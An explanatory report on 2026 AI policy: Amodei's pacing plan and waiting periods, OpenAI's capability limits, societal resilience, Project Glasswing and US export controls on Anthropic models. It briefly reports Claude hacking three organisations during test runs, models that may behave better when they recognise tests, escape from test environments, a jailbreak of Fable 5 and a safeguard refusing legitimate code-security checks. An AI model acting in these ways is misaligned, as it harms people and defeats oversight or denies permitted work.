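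Amodei's plan had three steps: independent evaluators inside each company, coordination among companies and governments in democracies, and attempted coordination with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to the first. Until February, its Responsible Scaling Policy had contained a promise to pause, but Amodei was now asking for something that would bind his competitors too.

Amodei thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so studying them would have taught researchers little about the dangers of stronger ones. He thinks a delay would be more useful now because current models show many of the relevant faults, and an extra year or two of work on alignment (making models behave as people intend) could greatly reduce the risk.

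On 30 November, Amodei (2026) proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* and described what Anthropic was doing voluntarily. The company had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of data. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, he wrote that no incident had prompted the delay and that it would last longer if the company wasn't satisfied with its progress by January. Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models.

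The company is also trying out a 14-day waiting period. For two weeks after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, its researchers may not use that model to make the next generation more capable. They may use it for safety and security work once they have confirmed that it is safe to do so, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), which also sets out Amodei's five principles for a law:

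1. Companies assess the risks before they start training a new frontier model or using it internally, as well as before release. They also disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed outside organisations test models and audit companies. The authorities can block a release, or internal training and use, if the risk is unacceptable.
3. Independent evaluators get access close to that of an employee.
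4. A company waits about 60 to 90 days before it uses a much more capable model to improve the next one. The regulator can extend the wait.
5. Safety and security standards rise with capability, and the authorities can stop the training or use of a model that reaches a given level without meeting them.

The fourth principle is a waiting period and the fifth is a capability limit. Together with the second, they would let American officials block a model, which they now have no power to do. The SAFE AI Act, one of the proposals before Congress, would go further by letting the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

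### What a waiting period does to self-improvement

A waiting period of 14 or 90 days delays progress by less than its full length, because researchers can keep using an older model in the meantime. Its effect grows as research speeds up.

Suppose a company needs 120 days to build its first new model. Once researchers are allowed to use a model, it doubles the speed at which they can build the next one. The table shows the day on which the company finishes its second, fourth and sixth models.

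| Model | No waiting period | 14 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second | Day 180 | Day 187 | Day 225 |
| Fourth | Day 225 | Day 246 | Day 330 |
| Sixth | Day 236 | Day 268 | Day 383 |

The 14-day wait delays the second model by a week and the sixth by about a month. A 90-day wait delays the sixth by almost five months. This supports Amodei's claim that even a short wait restrains self-improvement.

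But progress still accelerates under the 90-day rule. The fifth and sixth models arrive only 23 days apart. When the company finishes the sixth, the waiting periods for the fourth and fifth haven't ended, so evaluators have three models to examine at once. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a non-profit that works on AI safety, called Amodei's proposed waiting periods "too fast" and said they would let the industry get dangerously close to full self-improvement, according to Common Dreams. A stricter law could bar a company from finishing a new model until the previous waiting period was over, which would limit it to one model every 90 days.

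The example exaggerates the speed of self-improvement. According to The Straits Times, METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. That is the total effect so far, not the gain from each new model. A legislature would also have to define "much more capable" carefully, or a company could avoid the wait by making many small upgrades.

### Altman and Brockman's limit

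Hours after Amodei's sequel appeared, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, published a proposal. They want limits on how intelligent AI becomes relative to people, because even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control if nobody could understand it. The limits could rise as safety techniques improve and as people become more capable. A developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. OpenAI wants the criteria for the first threshold to focus on whether people can monitor what a model is doing.

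Bloomberg's *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* reports that Pachocki had suggested common limits on 22 November, without naming a first limit or a date. Altman and Brockman's proposal will not restrict anyone until someone specifies a number. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) points out that their text also leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits and what governments would do.

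OpenAI wants to base the number mainly on perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

Here N is the number of tokens in the text, and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit on capability would set a minimum perplexity.

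Companies divide text into tokens differently, which makes their perplexity figures hard to compare. If one company splits a passage into 250 tokens and its model has a perplexity of 10, a rival that splits the same passage into 200 tokens would report a perplexity of about 18 for an equally good model. Measuring per character instead of per token, on an agreed test text, would solve this problem.

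Improvements made after pretraining are harder to account for. According to InfoCom, Pachocki acknowledges that perplexity doesn't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning, the technique behind the jump in capability in 2024. A company could therefore stay within the limit while its models became much more capable. OpenAI also proposes using other evaluations, and its plan would probably have to rely mainly on them. It has published its perplexity figures over time, but they come from internal code that outsiders can't check.

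### The case for a ban

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. The bill, which has not become law, would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities. It would also pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal regulations were in place, according to Common Dreams. Sanders compared the situation to driving towards a cliff, where a sensible driver brakes instead of just easing off the accelerator. Common Dreams' *'Hit the Brakes'* reports that Representative Ro Khanna said Amodei's September plan didn't go nearly far enough and called for a stop to self-improving AI, with civil and criminal liability for developers.

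The supporters' best argument is that slowing down helps only if developers know when to stop. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that nobody can reliably determine how dangerous a future model will be. They say that approving models one at a time could therefore let companies "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval". If they are right, a 90-day examination might find nothing wrong with a model that later escapes human control, and no later measure could undo the escape.

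This is a stronger argument for the temporary pause than for the permanent ban. To enforce the ban, somebody has to decide whether a model surpasses human abilities, which also requires tests, and models already surpass people at some tasks and not at others. A pause on all advanced development avoids that decision. The pause's weakness is that Congress could end it by passing weak regulations, or prolong it for years by failing to agree on any, regardless of whether AI had become safer.

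A ban also gives up more benefits if the danger turns out to be manageable. A ban is easiest to defend for systems that could build their successors without human help, because developers could give up that ability and still sell models that write software or help doctors.

### Would rivals and China catch up?

The competitive pressure that weakened companies' pledges to pause also discourages them from slowing down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* points out that countries face the same problem.

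Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei estimates the leading US companies are often only a few months apart and Chinese models are generally 6 to 12 months behind American ones. If every American developer stopped for six weeks while Chinese developers kept going, the United States would lose about 12% to 23% of its lead. If American developers instead worked at half speed indefinitely, the lead would last one to two years. A short delay would therefore preserve most of the lead, but a long one would need Chinese participation or some other way to slow Chinese developers.

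The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei proposes combining pacing with restrictions on the sale of advanced chips to China and better protection against theft. Better protection against theft can make a delay worthwhile even for someone who cares only about the lead. If a theft would wipe out a nine-month lead, six weeks of security work makes up for the lost time if it makes the theft about 15 percentage points less likely.

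Political support is weak in both the United States and China. According to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Trump rejected the September proposal, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and China's *Global Times* called it an attempt to curb Chinese AI development. That complaint has some basis, since China would have to slow down and stay behind under a plan that pairs cooperation with export controls. The two governments have at least agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Mowshowitz thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei thinks it is, and wants him to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included every relevant country.

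Any agreement would also need verification. Inspectors could count missiles under the arms treaties that Anthropic took as its model, but a training run is harder to observe because it is a computation inside a building. The largest runs need many thousands of chips and a lot of electricity, so inspectors could track the chips and check how their owners use them. Tracking chips would work less well for research into better algorithms, which needs far less computing power.

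Evaluators embedded in AI companies could see such research directly. Amodei cites a precedent in banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's own staff. But Mowshowitz writes that AI companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly because they want to protect trade secrets. Without that access, a company that secretly continued the research would gain an advantage over the honest ones.

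### Collusion and shutting out newcomers

A joint slowdown could also break competition law. The US Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement among rivals to delay better products closely resembles one. Aiming for safety may not be a defence, since in 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' association's argument that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support.

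Companies can avoid part of this problem by acting without an agreement. Each can always delay its own model, as Anthropic did, or observe a waiting period if Congress requires one. For voluntary standards, companies can describe their plan to the Department of Justice, which will say in a letter whether it currently intends to challenge it. The letter doesn't protect them from lawsuits by customers or state governments.

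Officials could also help by issuing general guidance on sharing incident reports and test methods. In 2014 the department and the Federal Trade Commission issued similar guidance on cyber threats, announcing that properly designed sharing of information about them was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Officials should be much more careful about agreements on release dates, because a delay that puts none of the participants at a commercial disadvantage may harm their customers instead.

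The effect on newcomers depends on the rule. A capability limit mainly restrains the leading companies, so smaller ones can catch up. But audits, evaluators and secure computing clusters cost a start-up proportionally more. Amodei would apply his principles only to companies at or near the frontier, which would spare start-ups these costs until they get close to it.

There is also reason to doubt how hard Anthropic will push for strict rules. According to Common Dreams, Charlie Bullock of the research institute LawAI agrees with many of Amodei's proposals but noted that the only bill the company's lobbyists had promoted was an industry draft from October. That draft would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a dangerous model only if catastrophic harm was imminent. Amodei now says federal law should mostly be a minimum that states can exceed. Legislators can judge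 the proposals on their merits and check which bills the company supports.

### The cost of delayed benefits

Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. If AI eventually prevents a million deaths a year, reaching that point six weeks later would mean about 115,000 more deaths.

The true figure is probably much lower. Doctors and scientists can use existing models during the delay, and a new drug spends years in trials whichever model helped to find it. Even at the full 115,000, a reduction of one in 8,000 in the chance of a disaster that kills a billion people would make the delay worthwhile. But nobody can measure such a small change, and the same arithmetic could justify one six-week delay after another. A company or government that asks for more time should therefore be able to say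 what work it will do and what danger that work will reduce.

The case for short delays with a stated purpose is good, and a legally required waiting period is better than a voluntary one because it applies to competitors too. The case for an open-ended slowdown is weaker as long as nobody can verify that others are taking part.

### What would show that a delay had bought safety?

General measures of progress are too imprecise to show the effect of a six-week delay. At 14 points a year, the Epoch Capabilities Index rises 1.6 points in six weeks, while Epoch AI's forecast for November had a range of ten points. The delay may set progress back by less than 1.6 points, because Anthropic's small-scale research continues and the company could catch up in January with better methods.

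Anthropic reports that it found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues and is moving over 100 more employees to safety and security work. These figures indicate effort, but not how serious the flaws were, whether fixing them required a delay, or how many remain. A more informative measure would be to have the same outside team try to steal a model's parameters before and after the delay, with equal time and money.

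The rate of incidents would be useful too. In July Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that Claude had hacked three organisations, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. If each counts as one incident and nothing has changed, the chance of seeing none in another 141,000 similar runs is about 5%. Seeing none would be fairly good evidence of improvement, if the runs were independent and the model didn't behave better because it recognised the tests.

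A better test result after a delay in development might still be evidence of a better test environment rather than a better model. To find out which, testers could give the old and new models the same apparent chance to break out of a closed replica of the internet. If only the new model declines to take it, the work on alignment has probably helped. If both try and the controls stop them, the delay has improved security, which is also valuable but depends on the controls holding against more capable models.

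Testers should choose these measures before the delay ends, because a company under pressure to resume could pick whichever figure has improved. Anthropic could publish the results it needs to see before it starts pretraining in January. If it missed one and kept waiting, outsiders would have good evidence that it was setting the date by safety rather than by schedule.

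## How can society be made more resilient to harmful AI capabilities?

Delaying AI development gives people time to reduce its risks, but much of that work has to happen outside the AI companies. Water plants can update their control software, DNA suppliers can check what their customers order, and hospitals can store masks. These measures protect people even when a developer has no safety framework. Societies need them because a dangerous capability rarely stays with the company that first developed it.

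### How long a dangerous ability stays rare

Although the best models have become more expensive to train, matching a given level of ability gets cheaper. According to Help Net Security's *Nearly half of open-source AI projects never reach production* (2026), the price of the cheapest model about as good as GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, fell from $20 to $0.40 per million tokens in 36 months. The price therefore halved roughly every six months.

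In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner explains that a government can follow the most advanced models by watching a few companies with enormous computing clusters. But to keep a particular ability away from criminals, such as the skill to hack a power grid, it has to control more and more computers as that ability requires less computing power. Toner compares this to a world where a nuclear weapon needs less uranium every year, until inspectors have to watch everyone who owns a large plot of land.

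She proposes treating the gap between an ability's first appearance and its wide availability as an "adaptation buffer". During that time, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it.

Several researchers have estimated how long open-weight models take to catch up with proprietary ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures the lag as the number of days since a public proprietary model first reached an open model's score. The lag was 64 days when the weights of the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro came out on 4 November. It had grown to 93 days by 3 December and will keep growing until a better open model appears.

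The lag seems to be longer for cyberattacks. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a version of Epoch AI's index that covers only cyber skills. The UK's AI Security Institute found a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. Mozilla, which makes Firefox and campaigns for open models, compared the length of the tasks models can complete, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

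| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, best open model | General ability | 93 days |
| Raschka, best US open model | General ability | 177 days |
| Mozilla, from Tom's Hardware | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| AI Security Institute, from The Decoder | Cyber skills | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | Cyber skills | 6 to 7 months |

Few people can run the best open models on their own machines. Kimi K3, an earlier version of Kimi, takes up about 1.5 terabytes, and Mozilla recommends running it on at least 64 AI chips. The best open model that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below the leading model. The buffer is therefore longer against a lone amateur than against a criminal group that can rent a data centre.

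Suppose experts can tell three months ahead that a new model will be able to break into pump controls, and open models match it six months after it appears. Water companies then have a buffer of nine months to prepare. If they need twelve months to update their software, their plants are exposed for three months. Toner says the buffer can be lengthened by forecasting dangerous abilities earlier and by keeping new models private for longer. Updating the software faster would help just as much.

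A buffer can also end without warning. Toner points out that somebody might invent a technique that makes models already in circulation much better at hacking.

### Avoiding, resisting and recovering from harm

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi et al., 2024) sorts defensive measures by whether they help avoid a harmful use of AI, defend against it, or remedy the damage. Against AI-assisted sabotage of a water supply, for example, police can catch saboteurs to deter others, a plant can disconnect its pumps from the internet, and a city can keep tankers of drinking water ready.

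The effects of these measures multiply. Suppose saboteurs attack 20 plants a year and succeed at one in ten, and each success leaves 50,000 people without water for four days. That adds up to 400,000 person-days without water a year. If deterrence halves the number of attacks, better security halves the success rate and the tankers halve the time without water, the total falls to 50,000, an eighth of the original.

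No single measure has to be very good for this to work, but the measures must not fail together. If the attack that stops the pumps also cuts off the tanker drivers' phones, the third halving disappears. Few people have checked for such problems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.) calls current efforts at resilience to AI "uneven and largely untested".

### Project Glasswing

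The largest attempt so far to use an adaptation buffer began on 7 April 2026. Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, could surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, the company gave the model only to selected organisations so that they could repair their software first.

The first partners in Project Glasswing included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. IT Brew's *With Project Glasswing, CSA warns IT pros to prepare* (2026) reported that around 40 organisations were invited. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, a computer security non-profit, the programme had about 50 organisations by late May and later added about 150 more in over 15 countries.

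After the first month, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their own software. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. Anthropic did not say how many flaws the partners had fixed in total.

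Records are better for open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse. Much of the internet depends on this software, and volunteers maintain a lot of it. Anthropic itself scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) recorded how many flaws Anthropic had reported by 22 May and how many it knew maintainers had patched by then. Anthropic has since updated the figures.

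| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

The share of patched flaws doubled, but the backlog of reported flaws without a patch tripled, from about 1,500 to almost 4,500. Maintainers patched about 23 flaws a week over this period, while Anthropic reported about 150. At 23 a week, maintainers would need almost four years to clear the backlog, even if Anthropic reported no more flaws.

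The delay comes from a shortage of people. When Anthropic has a flaw checked before reporting it, someone at an outside security firm must reproduce it, judge its severity and write it up. By November these firms had confirmed 6,009 flaws, but only 1,862 had gone to maintainers by this route. Anthropic sent another 3,225 reports without an outside check. In May some maintainers asked the company to slow down because they needed more time to design patches. Patches for serious flaws took two weeks on average.

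Companies that repair their own code patch flaws faster. Customers of Claude Security, a tool Anthropic sells to businesses, patched over 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks, using a weaker model than Mythos Preview. The open-source figures therefore probably understate how much software the project has made safer.

### Doubts about the danger

According to IT Brew, some sceptics say the claim that Mythos Preview is too dangerous to release is a marketing strategy. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws and objected that Anthropic had published too little for anyone to check its claims.

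Other evidence supports Anthropic on the first point, at least for April. Mythos Preview completed the AI Security Institute's 32-step attack more often than GPT-5.5. Each model made only ten attempts, so the difference could be luck. GPT-5.5's successes also show that Mythos Preview did not remain the only model able to complete the attack for long. The institute's simulated network had nobody defending it.

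The most detailed criticism comes from Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that tracks software flaws. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compares ratings of the same flaws. Claude rated 91.5% of them serious, while the software's maintainers rated 51.3% serious. By that measure, Anthropic's early claims of thousands of serious flaws were probably inflated, though even half as many would still be a large number.

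VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (Garrity, 2026) counted only 217 fixed flaws in Anthropic's public ledger, while its dashboard showed 629. Whichever figure is right, Garrity's comparison of 217 fixes with all 37,966 findings is too harsh, because maintainers can't fix flaws that haven't been reported to them. The 217 fixes are about 4% of the reported flaws.

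Garrity also doubts that so many of the findings are real. The outside firms confirmed 94% of those they reviewed, but a newer Anthropic service sends its findings straight to maintainers. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had judged 25 of the 34 reports they received from it, and only six described a real security flaw, all of low severity. This is only one project, but it suggests that skipping the outside check moves a lot of work onto volunteers.

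His last argument is that attackers had used only two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws he could trace to Anthropic. This is weak evidence against the danger. Attackers use only a small share of all known flaws, and a flaw that defenders find and fix first should never appear in his count of flaws used in attacks. Anthropic was also warning about what could happen if criminals had the model, and the project was meant to keep it from them.

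### What the proofs for 123 libraries cover

Patching removes only the flaws that somebody has found. A formal proof can rule out every flaw of a certain kind, but writing one used to take experts years. Anthropic and its partner Theorem describe in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) how Claude proved security properties for 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs reuse.

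They started from existing fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether any makes it crash. Claude turned each test into a mathematical statement that no permitted input would cause a crash. It then wrote a proof about the compiled code, the instructions the processor runs, and a separate program called Rocq checked the proof.

Claude's no-crash proofs apply to inputs under 64 megabytes at 239 entry points, where the tests feed in data, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). The number of possible inputs of that size has over 150 million digits, so testing could never cover them all. One flaw Claude found during this work, in an image decoder, appeared only with an input of about 64 megabytes and more than 2 gigabytes of memory, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*.

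A proof of this kind doesn't depend on the adaptation buffer, because it holds however good the attacker's AI model is. But it covers only the stated property under the stated conditions. These proofs concern programs that do one thing at a time on RISC-V processors, which are much less common than the processors in ordinary computers. They also assume a simplified model of the Linux operating system.

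They also don't cover logic errors. A program may never crash and still open a valve for anyone who asks, without checking a password. To prove the program safe, somebody must first write down who may open the valve. Metz, in *Cyber Defence*, reports that this makes software harder to verify than mathematics, and that designers can't anticipate everything that happens once people use a program.

In an Anthropic experiment described in Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 reviewed source code for 21 known logic errors. It found 11 without help and 20 when the researchers told it which rule each program was supposed to follow. Newer models had memorized many of the older errors from their training, so the scores may be too high, but memorization doesn't explain why the rules helped so much. A water company could make its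 software easier to check by writing down what its pumps must never do.

### Screening orders for DNA

Defences against disease take longer to build than most software patches. Regulators authorised the first Covid-19 vaccines about eleven months after the new coronavirus's genome was published in January 2020. Even that exceptionally short interval is longer than any of the estimated lags for open models. Preparation for AI-assisted biological attacks therefore has to rely on measures that work before anyone has identified the disease.

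One such measure is to screen DNA orders. Laboratories buy custom DNA from specialised companies, and someone trying to build a virus might do the same. To screen an order, a company compares each sequence with a database of dangerous ones and checks who the customer is. If a sequence matches, a specialist decides whether the customer has a legitimate use for it.

In 2023, a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ordered disguised pieces of the 1918 flu virus from 38 DNA suppliers, and 36 shipped the order. In a study published in 2025, Microsoft scientists and their collaborators used AI to redesign 72 dangerous proteins into more than 70,000 variants, then ran the matching DNA sequences through four screening programs that suppliers use. Some of the programs missed many variants. After updates, the programs caught on average about 97% of the variants most likely to work like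 the original proteins.

The two results are not directly comparable, since the second test took place entirely on computers. But they suggest that getting every supplier to screen properly would do more good than slightly improving the best software, because an attacker needs only one careless supplier. The US screening rules that followed President Biden's 2023 order on AI applied to buyers with federal research funding, so private customers could still use suppliers that didn't screen.

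Screening also doesn't stop someone who already has the material or a machine that makes DNA. Toner's list of measures therefore includes better disease monitoring, drugs and vaccines that work against whole families of viruses, and stocks of protective equipment such as masks, which protect even against viruses that haven't been identified yet.

### Incident reports and emergency plans

Emergency planners need to know how AI systems fail, and the companies that run the systems usually find out first. Within weeks of OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic reviewed its own test runs and discovered Claude's attacks. If OpenAI had not disclosed the breach, other companies would have had less reason to look for similar incidents.

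The reporting duties in EU and Californian law can put careful companies at a disadvantage. Aviation has partly solved this problem. Since 1976 NASA has collected confidential reports of near misses from American pilots and air traffic controllers, and the aviation regulator generally doesn't penalise people for unintentional mistakes they report promptly. An AI regulator could offer similar protection to a company that reports a near miss, such as a model's failed attempt to leave its test environment. The protection would have to exclude incidents that caused harm, or companies could use a report to escape liability.

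Emergency planning limits the damage when other safeguards have failed. In December 2015, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. Technicians drove to the substations and restored power by hand within about six hours, because the equipment still had manual controls and the staff knew how to use them. A more modern grid with fewer technicians might have taken longer to restore.

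A water company can test its resilience by disconnecting its control computers for a day, with a crew standing by, and timing how long its staff take to restore the supply. The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) proposes measuring in advance how resilient whole societies are to advanced AI. It also describes a tension between preserving an existing system and changing it. For example, a plant that recovers from an attack by reinstalling its old software has preserved its system, but another attacker can exploit the same flaw.

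### When a patch helps the attacker

A patch protects only the people who install it, and it shows everyone else where the flaw was. In TechTarget's *First month of Mythos Preview testing exposes 10K flaws*, Jim Reavis, head of the Cloud Security Alliance, describes a new patch as a complete blueprint for an attack. Engineers have always been able to work backwards from a patch to the flaw, but with AI it takes much less time and skill.

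Suppose 100 plants use the same faulty software and 30 of them never install updates. If the maker publishes a patch, attackers learn about the flaw and can break into those 30. If the maker keeps the flaw secret, attackers who discover it themselves can break into all 100. Publishing is therefore better if attackers have more than a 30% chance of discovering the flaw themselves.

That chance rises as capable open models spread, which strengthens the case for publishing patches and makes it more important to reach the plants that don't update. The usual industry convention, which Anthropic follows, is to withhold the details of a flaw for about 45 days after the patch appears. This gives users some time to update, but attackers can still study the patch itself. For equipment that nobody can update, disconnecting it from the internet is often the only defence.

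### Who gets the early protection

Glasswing's first partners were mostly large companies. This makes sense because when Microsoft or the Linux Foundation repairs a flaw, everyone who installs the update gets the fix. But a town's water company may use specialised software that no partner makes, and it has no team to scan that software.

Small defenders were at a disadvantage again when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a public model related to Mythos, in June. Its safeguards sent cybersecurity questions to a weaker model. Protos' *Anthropic's new model refuses to find smart contract vulnerabilities* reports that developers of financial software couldn't use Fable 5 to check their own code, while the large Glasswing firms had access to Mythos 5. Security professionals could apply to a separate Anthropic programme to have some safeguards lifted. A US government order that month further complicated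 access to later Mythos models.

Wider access to the model would help more defenders but also raise the chance that a criminal could use it. It would be safer for a trusted body to run the model on behalf of small organisations. A national cybersecurity agency, for instance, could scan the control software of every water company and send each one only the results for its own systems.

### Resilience as an excuse for release

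The claim that society will adapt is a reasonable argument for releasing a dangerous model only if the people who must adapt have the time and money to do it. The argument is convenient for a developer that wants to release the model, because other people do most of the adapting.

In May, Anthropic wrote that it hoped to release models like Mythos, on the condition that it had stronger safeguards against misuse. The condition did not depend on how many software flaws had been fixed. At the time, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious open-source flaws Anthropic had reported to them. Relying on safeguards made sense for a model that runs on Anthropic's own computers, where filters can block dangerous requests, but it wouldn't for an open-weight model, because users can remove the safeguards.

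By November the buffer was running out. Seven months after Glasswing began, Kimi K3.1 Pro had overtaken Claude Fable 5 on Raschka's general measure, though its hacking skills may well lag further behind. If open models soon match Mythos Preview at finding flaws, most of the flaws Anthropic has reported will still be unpatched.

More money would help. If each flaw takes a maintainer ten hours to fix, at $100 an hour, fixing all 5,087 reported flaws would cost about $5 million, and a leading AI company could afford even ten times that. Money can't instantly produce people who understand an old program well enough to change it safely, but it can pay the volunteers who already do to spend more time on fixes. In *Expanding Project Glasswing*, Anthropic promises to shift its support from finding flaws towards fixing them and distributing the patches.

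For some dangers, no amount of preparation is likely to be enough. Toner limits her argument to people who misuse AI, because societies have long experience with the misuse of new tools but none with machines more capable than people. She also doubts that adaptation would work if several new dangers arrived within a few years. In those cases, a developer can't cite resilience as a reason to go ahead, because nobody can say what defenses to build.

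To reduce the risk of hacking, a developer could promise not to release a model until software maintainers have patched, say, 80% of the serious flaws the developer has reported and most users have installed the patches. The promise would need an end date, since a few slow projects could otherwise block the release forever. It would also no longer serve its purpose once an open model could find the same flaws.

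## What happened when the United States put export controls on an AI model?

In June 2026 the Trump administration used export controls to try to take a new AI model off the market, because no US law clearly gave it the power to block one. Congress designed these controls to keep sensitive goods and technology out of foreign hands. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*, this was the first time the administration had ordered an AI company to restrict access to a model.

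### From release to withdrawal

Anthropic released two versions of the same model on Tuesday 9 June. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer, and only selected partners in Project Glasswing could use it. Researchers at Amazon, an Anthropic investor, then found a jailbreak for Fable 5, a technique that gets around a model's safeguards.

Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly took the matter to the White House on Thursday. Senior officials, including Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, then spent about 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to take Fable 5 down voluntarily, according to NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act*, which relies on Politico's reporting.

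At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, Anthropic received a letter from Lutnick. The department didn't publish it, but Bloomberg saw a copy, and Business Standard carries Bloomberg's report. Anthropic needed a licence "until further notice" before it gave any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world. The restriction covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Lutnick gave no reason for it and threatened civil and criminal penalties.

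The letter did not forbid Americans to use the models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone that night. Officials had been asking for a complete shutdown, and Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, remarks that it may also have served a political purpose.

On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of "trusted partners", US organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure, to use Mythos 5 again. The permission also covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's. He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. The public had been without it for almost nineteen days, after three days of access.

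### How a letter turned access into an export

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, normally publishes lists of the goods, software and technologies that need an export licence. BIS can also use an "is informed" letter to tell a single company privately that it needs a licence for particular exports, even if the published lists don't require one.

The law firm Mayer Brown, writing on Mondaq, identifies the two legal authorities Lutnick cited. A section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

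To get from these authorities to the order, the department had to take four steps:

1. An AI model is a "technology" that the department can control.
2. Letting somebody use the model over the internet releases that technology to them.
3. Releasing it to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export. Lawyers call this a "deemed export".
4. The risk from a few countries' intelligence services justifies a licence requirement for every foreigner.

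Only the third step is well established. The first is not, because the law defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use another item, and Lutnick didn't identify that item. An earlier rule had covered a model's weights (its trained parameters), but not the model itself.

The second step was a larger change. When a customer in Canada asks Fable 5 a question, Anthropic's servers send back an answer, but the model stays where it is. BIS had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export if the provider transfers no technology or source code. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had also supported a bill to extend its authority to remote access. It would have had little reason to do so if it already had that authority.

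On the fourth step, Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking capabilities gave the department some basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services. But the firm finds no precedent for extending that worry to people of every nationality, whatever they use the model for.

Four members of the House, two from each party, asked in a US House of Representatives letter (2026) whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 law requires before it identifies an emerging technology. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that no interagency review had taken place and that the law didn't require one. Ordinary licence applications go to the State, Defense and Energy departments, so the government consulted less widely before imposing the licence requirement than it would have before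 granting a licence.

An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority. Courts generally dismiss challenges to orders that are no longer in force, so a judge might never decide whether this one was lawful.

### Two accounts of the same phone calls

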